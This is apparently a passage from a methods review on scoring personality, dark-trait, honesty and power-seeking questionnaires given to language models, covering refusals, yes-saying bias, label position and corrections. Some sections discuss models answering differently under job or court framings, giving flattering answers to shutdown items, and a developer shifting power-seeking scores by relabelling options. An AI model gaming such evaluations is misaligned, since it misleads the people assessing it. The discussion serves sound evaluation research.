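Stricter instructions reduced refusals in most of the models tested, but showing the model a sample answer introduced a new bias. When the sample ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C for about 85% of the questions in the largest Llama 2, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without a sample. The written answers were spread more evenly. In a trait questionnaire, a sample answer of "4" might well shift scores towards 4.

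### Refusal rates on trait items and political items

Lee and colleagues compared how often GPT-3.5 and seven small open models refused questions on ordinary and dark traits. They also wrote a test, TRAIT, which replaces self-descriptions with everyday situations. In each one, the user explains a problem and asks what to do, and the model picks one of four courses of action.

| Questionnaire | Refused in free text | Refused as multiple choice |
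|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 53.9% | 30.8% |
| Short Dark Triad | 45.7% | 27.7% |
| TRAIT, Big Five items | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| TRAIT, dark-trait items | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The models didn't refuse the dark questionnaire more often than the ordinary one. They seem to have refused mainly when asked to describe themselves, though counting any opening disclaimer as a refusal may have inflated the figures for self-descriptions. Averages over a whole questionnaire don't show which items the models refused, so they can't settle whether refusals cluster on loaded items. They also hide large differences between models and prompt templates. GPT-3.5 refused nothing on the Short Dark Triad, while Llama-3-8B refused 96% of it with one template and 30% with another.

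TRAIT has low refusal rates, but it asks the model to advise a user rather than describe itself. A model could recommend honesty to everyone who asks and still describe itself, or behave, differently. Asking for advice removes the missing answers but may also change the trait that the score measures.

Refusals of trait items have since become rare, at least under some conditions. Contreras found a refusal rate below 0.1% in each of 25 recent models, and a program could read 99.96% of the 258,097 replies. Those replies include answers to the Big Five Inventory, which the older models in the table often refused. Contreras's own items describe habits and avoid feelings, so they are less likely to prompt a refusal. The fixed reply format may also have suppressed refusals that would have appeared in free text.

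On political items, refusal rates can vary with the model, the language and the amount of background given. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, in four languages and with three amounts of background. With a short summary in German, six models answered every question, two left one or two unanswered, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98%. Gemini's refusal rate fell to 13% with the full official text and to 54% when the short summary was in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Grok 4.20, by contrast, refused more often with longer texts in French (50–73% of questions) and German (22–27%), and refused under 9% in all other conditions.

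A refusal rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence of the same model's rate with another. The rates also depend on the coding rule. For example, Barmettler counts ambiguous replies and replies of several paragraphs as refusals, including neutral essays.

### The middle option is not a refusal

Some researchers replace a missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. In the ten-item example, a 3 for each refused item gives a score of 2.4. The midpoint can be badly wrong on scales where nearly every model scores low. If the models that answer a psychopathy scale average 1.5, a model that refuses every item would receive a 3 and appear to be the most psychopathic.

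Barmettler used the midpoint for missing answers to a second set of political questions, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire given to 72 models. Barmettler then repeated the analysis with the missing answers set to other values, including both ends of the scale, and the models were left of the parliament's centre every time. This check makes the midpoint defensible here. The study excluded four models that had refused more than a quarter of the questions, so the finding describes only models that usually answer.

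When a model does choose the middle option, its answer is also hard to interpret. A 3 on "I worry about things" could mean that the model worries sometimes, that it can't tell, or that the question doesn't apply. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) cite research on people that found middle categories added ambiguity and did not reliably indicate neutrality. They conclude that offering "neutral" is not the same as offering a way to decline.

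Wang and colleagues included a "Refused" option, and other questionnaires could easily add something similar, such as "I prefer not to answer". However, how often a model declines to choose depends on the answer format. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put the same questions to three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters as multiple choice, as Likert ratings and as open questions. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is scared of failing because maths is too hard, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. Gemma chose "Undetermined" from the list but answered "The boy" in free text. Mistral chose the boy from the list, but its open answer was that the text did not directly say so.

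Across all the items, which concern gender bias rather than traits, changing the format reversed some rankings. To compare ratings with the other formats, Merzlyakova and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the Likert scale as "unknown". This is practical, but it assumes that a middle answer is equivalent to declining to answer, which Wachter and colleagues reject. Tjuatja and colleagues' results with an added "don't know" option also suggest that the two differ.

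### Modelling refusals separately

Wachter and colleagues counted declining to answer as a response and reported how often it happened. They had models reply freely to 105 political statements, and another model classified each reply as one of four degrees of agreement or as "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 declined 93% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B declined 55%. After further training on partisan texts, versions of both models declined between 0.4% and 13% of the time.

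The analysis has two stages. The first uses item response theory to model the probability of declining statement $i$. In its standard form this is

$$\Pr(\text{decline}_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to decline. The value of $\beta_i$ is the tendency at which a model declines the statement half the time, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the statement separates models that decline from models that answer. The second stage takes only the answered statements and estimates a separate score for political leaning. Each statement has its own thresholds for the degrees of agreement.

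Those thresholds help when a model refuses selectively. If a model answers only the mild items, a plain average is too low, whereas the second stage adjusts for how easy each statement is to agree with. The second stage can't correct the score if the model declines exactly those statements it would have answered inconsistently with the rest, because the answers it did give don't show that inconsistency.

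The method also needs many respondents. Wachter and colleagues counted 105 replies from each of six models as 630 respondents, but repeated replies from one model are not independent. They describe the work as a pilot study. Its conclusion that ordinary models avoid political positions more than they favour one side is based on two untuned models, one old and one very small.

### Reporting the limits and coding free text

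Researchers can bound a score without a statistical model by counting every refusal first as a no and then as a yes. Mistral Large voted yes in 82% of its readable Romansh answers to the referendum questions, but gave no usable answer to 42% of the questions. Barmettler calculates that its yes rate across all the questions would be between about 48% and about 90%. In German, the same model answered every question and voted yes on 17%, so its yes rate is higher in Romansh even if every refusal counts as a no.

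Trait scores can be compared in the same way. The model in the ten-item example, whose score lies between 1.6 and 3.2, ranks below a model that answered everything and scored 3.5, but it can't be ranked against one that scored 2.5. At the 46% refusal rate that Lee and colleagues found on the Short Dark Triad, the limits are 1.8 points apart on a five-point scale, and most rankings would be impossible. At a rate of 0.1%, they are 0.004 points apart, and how refusals are handled hardly matters.

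Some researchers compare models only on the items that every model answered. The models are then scored on the same questions, but these may be the mildest ones, in which case the comparison covers a weaker version of the trait.

Coding free-text replies can narrow the limits, because some replies that pick no option still lean one way. But an untrained model may not sort replies accurately enough. When Wang and colleagues asked a small model to sort replies into the answer options or "refused", it got 35% right without examples and 72% with four examples in the prompt. Training it on 80 hand-labelled replies, which is little work for most studies, raised this to 96%.

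In the ten-item example, suppose two of the four refusals are essays that clearly reject a forward-keyed statement. Each of those items would then score 1 or 2, and the upper limit for the full scale would fall from 3.2 to 2.6.

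## How do these biases distort scores on honesty and power?

A bias toward agreeing can raise one dark-trait score three times as much as another, and it slightly lowers the best-known honesty score. The effect depends on the share $p$ of reverse-scored items in each scale, because a bias of $b$ points per answer adds $(1 - 2p)\,b$ to the score.

### How the scales are keyed

All nine Machiavellianism items in the Short Dark Triad, such as "Most people can be manipulated", are forward-keyed, while three of the nine narcissism items and two of the nine psychopathy items are reverse-keyed. *Scoring Keys for the 60-Item Version*, the key to the short HEXACO questionnaire, reverses six of the ten Honesty-Humility items. The last column shows how a yes-saying bias of 0.5 points changes each score.

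| Scale | Items | Reverse-keyed | Weight on the bias | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 9 | 0 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Narcissism | 9 | 3 | +0.33 | +0.17 |
| Psychopathy | 9 | 2 | +0.56 | +0.28 |
| Honesty-Humility (HEXACO-60) | 10 | 6 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The keying of Honesty-Humility is close to balanced overall, but not within each of its four parts. According to *Scoring Keys for the 60-Item Version*, both modesty items are reverse-keyed, so the same bias lowers modesty by 0.50 points. It lowers fairness by 0.17, raises sincerity by 0.17 and leaves greed avoidance unchanged. Modesty is also the part most closely related to wanting power. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, describe people with very high Honesty-Humility as feeling no special entitlement to elevated social status. A model that tends to agree with items could appear conceited on the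 modesty items while its overall Honesty-Humility score barely changed.

Questionnaires about values usually have no reverse-keyed items. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents rate how similar they are to a described person, and the power items describe someone who wants to be rich or in charge. A bias of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the raw power score. The standard scoring then subtracts the respondent's average rating across all the values, which removes a constant bias. The adjusted score measures how much a model values power relative to its other values, so two models can get the same score even if one rates every value a point higher.

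The Short Dark Tetrad, the successor to the Short Dark Triad, dropped reverse-keyed items, so nothing offsets the effect of yes-saying on any of its scales. *An Examination of the Role of Inverted Dark Tetrad Items* reports that the newer questionnaire provides little information about people who are low on the traits, and that reversed items can help with this. Language models often score low on dark traits, so the Short Dark Triad is probably the better choice for them.

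### Can agreeing produce the ranking of dark traits?

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) gave several questionnaires to GPT-3 in December 2022 for *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, and to six more models in June 2024 for a revised version. Each model answered twice, five days apart, after a prompt asking it to pretend to be human. The table shows each model's average across the two occasions, alongside published human averages.

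| Respondent | Honesty-Humility | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.30 | 3.15 | 2.82 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3 | 4.91 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.91 | 3.34 | 3.06 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4 | 3.85 | 2.17 | 2.61 | 1.84 |
| GPT-4o | 4.54 | 2.28 | 2.72 | 1.89 |
| Gemini | 4.16 | 2.44 | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Llama 3 | 4.57 | 2.45 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Mixtral | 4.47 | 3.89 | 2.56 | 2.17 |

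Psychopathy is the lowest dark trait in six of the seven models and ties for lowest in GPT-3. Acquiescence alone can't produce that result. If a model's true level were 3 on all three traits, a bias of +0.5 would give 3.50 for Machiavellianism, 3.28 for psychopathy and 3.17 for narcissism. A bias of −0.5 would reverse the order but leave psychopathy in the middle, because acquiescence shifts its score more than narcissism's and less than Machiavellianism's.

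The order of the other two traits is less certain. GPT-3.5 scored 0.28 points higher on Machiavellianism than on narcissism, and a yes-saying bias of 0.42 points would produce that gap even if the two traits were equal. Mixtral's gap of 1.33 would take a bias of 2 points, which would push its answers to the reversed narcissism items past the end of the scale, so yes-saying alone can't explain its higher Machiavellianism score.

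GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3 score 0.44 to 0.73 points higher on narcissism than on Machiavellianism, the reverse of the order in people. Nay-saying would produce this pattern. A model that answered 2 to every item would score 2.00 for Machiavellianism, 2.44 for psychopathy and 2.67 for narcissism, and GPT-4's Machiavellianism and narcissism scores are close to those values. GPT-4 scores lower than people by 0.98 points on Machiavellianism, 0.34 on psychopathy and 0.21 on narcissism, and nay-saying lowers the three scores in the same order, from most to least.

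The content of the reversed items is another possible cause. In the narcissism scale, they are about hating attention, feeling embarrassed by compliments and being an average person. A chatbot could truthfully disagree with all three, and each disagreement raises its narcissism score. The reversed psychopathy items are about avoiding danger and never having been in trouble with the law, and a chatbot could truthfully agree with both. If it gave these five answers in their strongest form and strongly disagreed with every forward-keyed item, it would score 1.00 on Machiavellianism and psychopathy and 2.33 on narcissism. The request to pretend to be human should have made literal answers less common in this study but may not have eliminated them.

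In a later test without such a request, Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, told Llama-3.3-70B only that it was taking a personality questionnaire. It scored 3.00 on Machiavellianism and 1.65 on psychopathy, and its overall average of 2.56 implies about 3.03 on narcissism. Psychopathy was again the lowest, and the other two traits were about equal.

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* tested seven models, including Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3, on about 1,000 TRAIT scenarios per trait. Each scenario offered two darker and two milder courses of action in random order, and the score was the share of darker choices. The median score was highest for Machiavellianism, lower for narcissism and lowest for psychopathy, with most psychopathy scores near zero. Yes-saying can't explain this ranking because the scenarios contain no statements to agree with.

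Even an unbiased ranking doesn't show which dark trait is strongest in a model, because some scales have more extreme items than others. Many decent people would agree with the Machiavellianism item "It's not wise to tell your secrets", whereas the psychopathy item "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" is more extreme. PsyToolkit's *Short Dark Triad* page lists human averages of 3.1 for Machiavellianism, 2.8 for narcissism and 2.4 for psychopathy. Researchers should therefore compare a model with people on each trait separately, though a bias will still distort the Machiavellianism comparison most.

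### High honesty scores

All seven models that Bodroža and colleagues tested scored above the human Honesty-Humility average of 3.30, five of them by more than one human standard deviation. Acquiescence is a poor explanation because the study used the 100-item HEXACO, which mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and a model must distinguish between the two kinds to score above 4. On the 60-item version, which also mixes them, a model that repeated one answer throughout would score between 2.6 and 3.4 for Honesty-Humility.

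The researchers also compared each model's answers to individual items across the two occasions. Agreement on Honesty-Humility was good for Llama 3 (0.87), acceptable for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, low for Mixtral (0.22) and close to zero for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini. Near-zero agreement has different causes in different models. GPT-3's mean of 4.91 and standard deviation of 0.13 imply two scores of about 4.8 and 5.0. A score of 5.0 means every recoded answer was a 5, which leaves no differences between items to compare with the other occasion, so GPT-3 had near-zero agreement even though it scored near the top of the scale both times. The figures for GPT-4 imply scores of about 3.4 and 4.3, so its honesty score changed by almost a point in five days.

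Results also varied between studies. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave the 60-item HEXACO to 365 people and hundreds of times each to three GPT models. GPT-4 averaged 4.63 on honesty, compared with 3.85 in the earlier study. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.60, compared with 3.91, and people averaged 3.58, compared with 3.30. The versions of the questionnaire, the prompts and possibly the model versions differed, so the changes can't be attributed to any one cause. GPT-3.5 looked more honest than people in the earlier study but about as honest in this one.

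Some Honesty-Humility items are also easy for a chatbot to answer virtuously. One is the statement that having a lot of money isn't especially important to the respondent, and another is about stealing a million dollars if nobody would ever find out. A chatbot has no use for money, so its answers could be accurate and still reveal nothing about whether it invents sources or misreports the results of its own work.

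### Honest and dishonest respondents can give the same answer

An honest respondent agrees with "I tell the truth", and so does a liar who wants to appear honest. How much the answer reveals depends on how often each kind of respondent would give it:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{honest} \mid \text{agrees})}{\Pr(\text{dishonest} \mid \text{agrees})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{agrees} \mid \text{honest})}{\Pr(\text{agrees} \mid \text{dishonest})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{honest})}{\Pr(\text{dishonest})} .$$

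Suppose 98% of honest and 95% of dishonest respondents agree, and the two groups are equally common. Agreement raises the probability of honesty from 50% to only 50.8%. Disagreement raises the probability of dishonesty to 71%, but it is rare. Asking ten similar questions helps little if a dishonest respondent gives the good answer to all of them.

A questionnaire can rank a dishonest respondent above an honest one. Suppose an honest respondent accurately reports a true score of 4 on a 5-point scale. A dishonest respondent has a true score of 2 but exaggerates by 80% of the distance to the top of the scale, and so reports 4.4. This is a bigger problem for honesty than for most traits because dishonesty itself makes a false answer more likely. Someone who worries a lot, by contrast, may have no reason to hide it.

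These biases distort people's scores, but only to a limited extent. In the developers' own study of 65 people, scores on the Short Dark Triad correlated between 0.34 and 0.57 with ratings of the same traits by someone who knew the person well. Many people evidently admit to unattractive tendencies on a questionnaire. The Honesty-Humility questions are also mostly about temptation, flattery and entitlement, which people may admit to more readily than lying.

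Berg and Lulla show that a model's self-description can change without a matching change in its choices. They amplified features of Llama-3.3-70B, patterns of internal activity that an interpretability tool had labelled. Amplifying three features with labels such as "Narcissistic" raised the model's overall Short Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96, but its average on 12 scenarios about exploitation, callousness and similar behaviour barely changed, from 1.38 to 1.33. Three other features, which they chose by comparing dark and kind replies, changed both scores. The model answered the scenarios with ratings from 1 to 5, so they measure only stated choices, and the results come from one model.

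The same study also tested whether the model would lie. In one game, the model saw the payoffs of two options and advised a trusting partner which to take. Its messages were the same in every condition, even when a Machiavellian persona raised its Short Dark Triad score to 4.66. Berg and Lulla conclude that deception may be separate from exploitation inside the model, but a label or position bias could explain why the messages didn't change, since the model still recommended Option B when the payoffs were swapped. Two scenarios about deception are better evidence. The model's answers to both stayed at 1, the lowest value, when the researchers amplified the features that changed its other choices.

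### Lie scales and impression management

Lie scales ask about small faults that nearly everyone has, and they work on people because very few could truthfully deny every fault. If 80% of people have each of six faults, and the faults are independent, only about one person in 16,000 could truthfully deny all six. A chatbot may be able to do so, so its score mostly measures how little the items apply to it.

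A lie scale for models would need to ask about faults that models demonstrably have, such as confidently stating something false or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Researchers could measure how often a model does each of these and count a denial as false only when it contradicts that model's measured behaviour. The fault-admitting items that Contreras avoided would suit such a scale. But a false denial might come from ignorance, since Blandfort and Pawar found models poor at predicting their own behaviour.

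Impression-management scales also measure exaggerated virtue. Bodroža and colleagues used one that runs from 1 to 7 and has two parts. Agentic management is exaggerating one's competence and status, and communal management is exaggerating one's warmth and obedience to rules. People asked to answer honestly averaged 3.41 on the agentic part and 3.50 on the communal part.

| Model | Agentic management | Communal management |
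|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.05 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| GPT-4o | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3 | 4.60 | 5.25 |
| Mixtral | 3.70 | 4.10 |

Only Llama 3 scored more than one human standard deviation above the human average on communal management. Bodroža and colleagues infer that the models' answers about communal qualities have no strong response bias, and that their high scores on kindness and honesty "could be considered as true". This inference is too strong, because a model could give inflated answers to honesty items and ordinary answers to impression-management items, especially if the latter describe situations that a chatbot doesn't encounter. A model that gave the middle answer to every item would also score 4, well within the normal human range.

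The published means are weak evidence in the other direction. Across the seven models, communal management and Honesty-Humility correlate at about 0.53, as they would if self-flattering answers raised both. But seven models are far too few to settle the question, and the same correlation could appear if some models were better behaved than others. The two scores are also related in people, so subtracting impression management from an honesty score could remove some of the real honesty.

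GPT-4o and Llama 3 scored more than one standard deviation above people on agentic management, but these scores may not reflect exaggeration, since a model that claims to know more than most people may be right. Researchers can tell whether such a claim is exaggerated only by checking it, which they can often do by giving the model an exam.

### Do honesty items and dark items form the expected factors?

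Factor analysis identifies groups of items that rise and fall together. If a questionnaire works as intended, the Honesty-Humility items should form one group, and their scores should fall as dark-trait scores rise. Peereboom and colleagues tested both predictions with the 60-item HEXACO and the 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which covers psychopathy, entitlement, cruelty and rage. They collected 401 replies from each model, at random temperatures between 0 and 1, and discarded the few that didn't answer.

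People's answers to the HEXACO mostly formed the expected factors, but those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. GPT-4 had one small factor made up only of Honesty-Humility items. A later version, GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the factor analysis impossible.

Variation between replies in a model's tendency to agree, $b$, would create a factor of reverse-keyed items. After recoding, every reverse-keyed answer contains $-b$, so these answers rise and fall together as $b$ changes, whatever the items are about. A model that sometimes misread reversed statements could produce a similar factor.

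Peereboom and colleagues also suggest that the traits may not exist in the models, but the design can't show this. The 401 replies come from one model with one prompt, so the model's trait level may hardly vary between them, and factor analysis can only find what varies. If one person answered a questionnaire 401 times in one afternoon, the differences would mostly reflect inattention and chance, and few people would conclude that the person had no personality. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis needs a model to behave like a population instead of an individual.

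The relation between honesty and dark traits is easier to interpret. This table gives the correlations with Honesty-Humility.

| Dark trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | +0.41 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | +0.41 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | +0.40 | −0.22 | no variation |
| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | +0.41 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

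GPT-3.5 apparently became more honest and more sadistic at the same time. It scored 1.68 on cruelty, on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 1.15 for people. The averages suggest a less alarming cause than this difference could imply for safety. GPT-3.5's four dark trait scores were between 1.68 and 1.70, with standard deviations of 1.66 or 1.67. This pattern would be expected if about one reply in seven gave answers close to 6 on all four scales and the rest gave 1 throughout.

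In those replies, GPT-3.5 may have read the answer codes backwards, as if the highest one meant "Not at all like me". This would also help explain the positive correlation with honesty if the affected replies happened to have higher Honesty-Humility scores. Yes-saying explains the correlation less well, because agreeing with everything slightly lowers Honesty-Humility scores. Checking the individual replies would show whether the codes were reversed. The average cruelty score of 1.68 probably describes neither group of replies.

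The dark-trait answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a standard check of whether factor analysis is appropriate. Peereboom and colleagues take this to mean that nothing underlies the answers. But in a second check, some items could be predicted almost perfectly from the others, so the answers may instead have been too closely correlated for factor analysis to separate them.

### Job interviews and court reports

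*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* tested how far dark-trait scores depend on the setting described in the prompt. The baseline prompt said that the answers were private and nobody would judge them. Of the two fake-good prompts, one described an assessment for a post at a psychological treatment centre, and the other a court review of whether a prisoner was ready for less restrictive custody. Of the two fake-bad prompts, one described a leadership post that required decisions harmful to staff, and the other a forensic evaluation in which signs of impairment could lead to treatment instead of prison. None of these four prompts told the model how to answer.

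| Setting | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-good, job | Fell in most models | Fell in all seven |
| Fake-good, court | Smaller falls, with a few slight rises | Mostly small falls, but rose in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
| Fake-bad, job | Rose in most models | Varied, with many small changes or falls |
| Fake-bad, court | Mixed | Varied, with many small changes or falls |

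Psychopathy scores had little room to fall because several models started near zero. Mistral Large 3 started relatively high, and its score fell substantially in both fake-good settings.

These changes may come from the role rather than from faking. A model playing an applicant for a job caring for patients may choose kinder actions because the role calls for them, and the leadership prompt describes a job that involves hard decisions. The court settings gave weaker and less consistent results, perhaps because it is less obvious which answer would help. Each setting also had only one wording, so some of the difference between the job and court results may come from details of the prompts.

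In another experiment, the researchers explicitly told the models to seem ruthless or severely impaired. In the job setting, most models chose the darker action at least 70 percentage points more often for Machiavellianism and narcissism. The increases in the court setting were smaller but still substantial. Low baseline scores therefore don't mean a model can't produce dark answers.

Refusals here mainly affect the scores of GPT-4.1. Most models left fewer than 3% of the scenarios unanswered even with explicit instructions, but GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to between 37.4% and 61.1%, particularly in the court setting. The answers it did give were among the darkest. At the 61.1% omission rate, a score based only on usable answers would cover just the 38.9% of scenarios on which GPT-4.1 complied. Even if all those answers were dark, the share of dark answers over all the scenarios could be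 anywhere from 38.9% to 100%.

### Power-seeking items with lettered options

Power-seeking items offer courses of action instead of statements, so yes-saying matters less and the position of the power-seeking option matters more. In the model-written collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022, the power-seeking answer has the first label, A, in 37.7% of items. If every item had two options, it would be B in the other 62.3%.

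But the items have between two and seven options, and the expected share falls as options are added. If half the items had two options and half had four, a balanced set would put the power-seeking answer first 37.5% of the time. The overall figure therefore can't show whether the collection is balanced. Researchers need to count the positions separately for each number of options. The overall figure does show that 50% is the wrong benchmark for indifference, because a model choosing at random from such a balanced set would score about 38%.

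If a two-option test is unbalanced, its score depends on the model's preferred label. Let $q$ be the share of items on which the power-seeking option is A, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be how often the model chooses that option when it is A or B. The score is

$$q\,p_A + (1 - q)\,p_B .$$

A model that chooses the power-seeking option 90% of the time when it is labeled A and 30% of the time when it is labeled B scores 60% on a balanced test. The same model scores 53% if the power-seeking option is A on 37.7% of items, and 67% if it is A on 62.3%. A developer could therefore make the model appear less power-seeking by changing only which letter usually labels that option.

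These items are forced choices, but their options usually aren't matched for attractiveness, which is what makes forced choice resistant to flattery. In the shutdown item that Jones and colleagues print, accepting the shutdown is plainly the answer that makes an AI look safe. In their item about a government agency, the options are less obviously good and bad, but a model might choose to write the new policies because that seems more useful, not because it wants power. A low score on the first kind of item may come from flattery, and a high score on the second kind from helpfulness. Pairing options that are equally attractive and equally useful would reduce both problems, though such items would be hard to write.

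Refusals can change the score as much as the labels do. Suppose a model chooses the power-seeking option on 30% of two-option items, chooses the modest option on 30%, and refuses the remaining 40%. Counting refusals as modest gives a power-seeking score of 30%, and dropping them gives 50%. If the model could have chosen either option on the refused items, the true share of power-seeking choices lies between 30% and 70%.

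Counting a refusal as a modest answer is hard to defend if the score is supposed to predict behaviour, because a model that declines to say whether it would resist being shut down might still resist.

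## How should corrections be combined, and how can one tell that they worked?

Each correction deals with one or two biases and leaves the others in the score, so researchers usually need several. But some corrections interfere with each other.

| Correction | Detects | Removes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced keying | A constant lean towards agreement or one end of the scale | That lean, unless answers hit the end of the scale | Flattery, midpoint answering, extreme answering |
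| Option shuffling | A preference for a place or a label, if the two move separately | A constant preference of either kind | Agreement, flattery |
| Desirability matching | Flattery, by comparison with ordinary ratings | Much of the shift towards flattering answers | Position bias, and real differences in overall level |
| One item per conversation | The effect of the other items, by comparison with the whole test | That effect | Any bias that a single item can trigger |
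| Refusal coding | Refusals, and which items prompt them | Nothing, but it sets limits on the score | Refusals hidden by a restricted reply format |

Restricting replies to the digits 1 to 5 makes shuffling easy but hides refusals. Dropping refused items or choosing items for their internal consistency can unbalance a balanced scale. In the 25 models that Contreras tested, the extraversion scale of the Big Five Inventory had an alpha of 0.17, compared with 0.93 for its forward-keyed items alone. Contreras used only the forward-keyed items afterwards. Their average was 3.89, against 3.26 for the reverse-keyed items, which suggests that the models added about 0.3 points to each answer. The shorter scale looks far more reliable but keeps all of that bias.

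### A crossed design for one scale

Crossing the corrections means using them in every combination, so that a researcher can measure each bias while holding the others constant. For example, a researcher might give a model a conscientiousness scale with five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items. Every item is asked in four layouts, with "Strongly agree" either first or last in the list and numbered either 5 or 1. The model answers all four layouts twice, once with each item in its own conversation and once with the whole scale in a single prompt.

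The numbers in the next table are invented. They are average answers, converted so that 5 always means strong agreement.

| "Strongly agree" is | Forward-keyed, item alone | Reverse-keyed, item alone | Forward-keyed, whole scale | Reverse-keyed, whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last, numbered 5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| First, numbered 5 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Last, numbered 1 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
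| First, numbered 1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Average | 3.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Each bias then comes from a different comparison. The first three use only the answers to items asked alone.

| Bias | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for high numbers | Half the gap between 3.7 (agreement is 5) and 2.9 (agreement is 1) | 0.4 |
| Preference for the end of the list | Half the gap between 3.5 (agreement is last) and 3.1 (agreement is first) | 0.2 |
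| Agreement | Average of 3.7 (forward-keyed) and 2.9 (reverse-keyed), minus the midpoint of 3 | 0.3 |
| Effect of the whole scale | Trait score of 4.0 with the whole scale, minus 3.4 with items alone | 0.6 |

Each trait score is calculated the usual way, as the midpoint plus half the difference between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers. The ordinary layout in the first row gives the same 3.4 as all four layouts together, because the first three biases shift answers to both kinds of item equally. A researcher who has a balanced scale and wants only the score therefore gains little from the extra layouts, unless answers reach the end of the scale.

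Changes of order and label matter much more for a scale without reverse-keyed items. In this example, such a scale would score 4.3 in the ordinary layout and 3.7 after averaging over all four layouts. The remaining error of 0.3 comes from the model's tendency to agree, which changing the order or labels cannot remove.

### What the design costs and what it can't separate

One pass takes 40 calls for the single items and four for the whole scale. Thirty passes take 1,320 calls per model, about an eighth of the 10,320 that Contreras used. Thirty passes of a 60-item scale would take 7,320. Researchers who already ask each item 30 times can spread those calls over the four layouts, at seven or eight per layout, without making more calls.

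Using only the first and last layouts halves the number of calls. The preferences for high numbers and for the end of the list still cancel in the average, but the researcher can measure only their sum, 0.6. Desirability matching needs a separate form because each matched pair involves two traits. Asking thirty pairs in both orders adds 60 calls per pass.

Refusals should be counted separately for each layout and context. If a model refuses two reverse-keyed items only when it sees the whole scale, the averages for the two contexts cover different items. Comparing only the items the model answered in both contexts avoids this problem, but the full score still needs its upper and lower limits.

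Even the complete design leaves several explanations tangled together:

- The 3.4 may already contain flattery, because a single item can be enough to prompt a flattering answer.
- The 0.6 could come from flattery, from a clearer understanding of the task, or from the model keeping its answers consistent within one prompt. Placing an item among nine statements unrelated to personality would show how much comes from having other statements in the prompt at all.
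- The 0.3 could come from mild wording. The order and label comparisons use the same items throughout, but the keying comparison uses different statements, and anyone might agree with "I sometimes forget things". Writing every statement in both directions reduces this problem. A model that misreads reversed statements can also look agreeable.
- Midpoint answering shrinks every effect in the table, and nothing in the design reveals it.

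### Does the measured bias fall?

A correction that works should reduce the bias it targets, but some easy checks of this are uninformative. Agreement cancels out of a balanced score by arithmetic, so a researcher who measures agreement in the corrected score will find none, whether or not any trait remains. A model that answers 3 to every item also passes, because all four comparisons are then zero.

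A more useful check is to split the scale in half and see whether models rank in the same order on both halves. Suppose bias accounts for 85% of the differences between models, which is typical of what Meyer and colleagues found on their personality questionnaire. If one half contains only forward-keyed items and the other only reverse-keyed ones, scores on the two halves should correlate at 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, ignoring noise, so the models that look most conscientious on one half would tend to look least conscientious on the other.

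Two balanced halves should correlate positively if the models really differ in the trait. A correlation near zero would mean that the correction had removed the bias and left little besides noise. This is a realistic outcome, given how low consistency was on the balanced measures in Meyer and colleagues' study.

In Contreras's study, scores from the first 15 runs and the last 15 correlated at 0.965 or higher. Such repeatability doesn't show that a correction removed the bias, because a model consistently biased toward high numbers would also repeat its score almost exactly.

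### Does the score recover a known profile?

Researchers can't know a model's true conscientiousness, but they can assign a level in the prompt and check whether the questionnaire scores match it. Serapio-García and colleagues built a method for this that uses 104 adjectives to set each trait at one of nine levels. Okada and colleagues used assigned profiles to show that their matched pairs kept much of the trait information while reducing flattery.

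Researchers should check the slope as well as the correlation between assigned and recovered levels. The slope is how much the score changes when the assigned level rises by one point. Midpoint answering, which the crossed design misses, can halve the differences between characters and leave the correlation perfect, but a slope well below 1 can reveal it. A constant shift towards flattering answers changes neither the correlation nor the slope.

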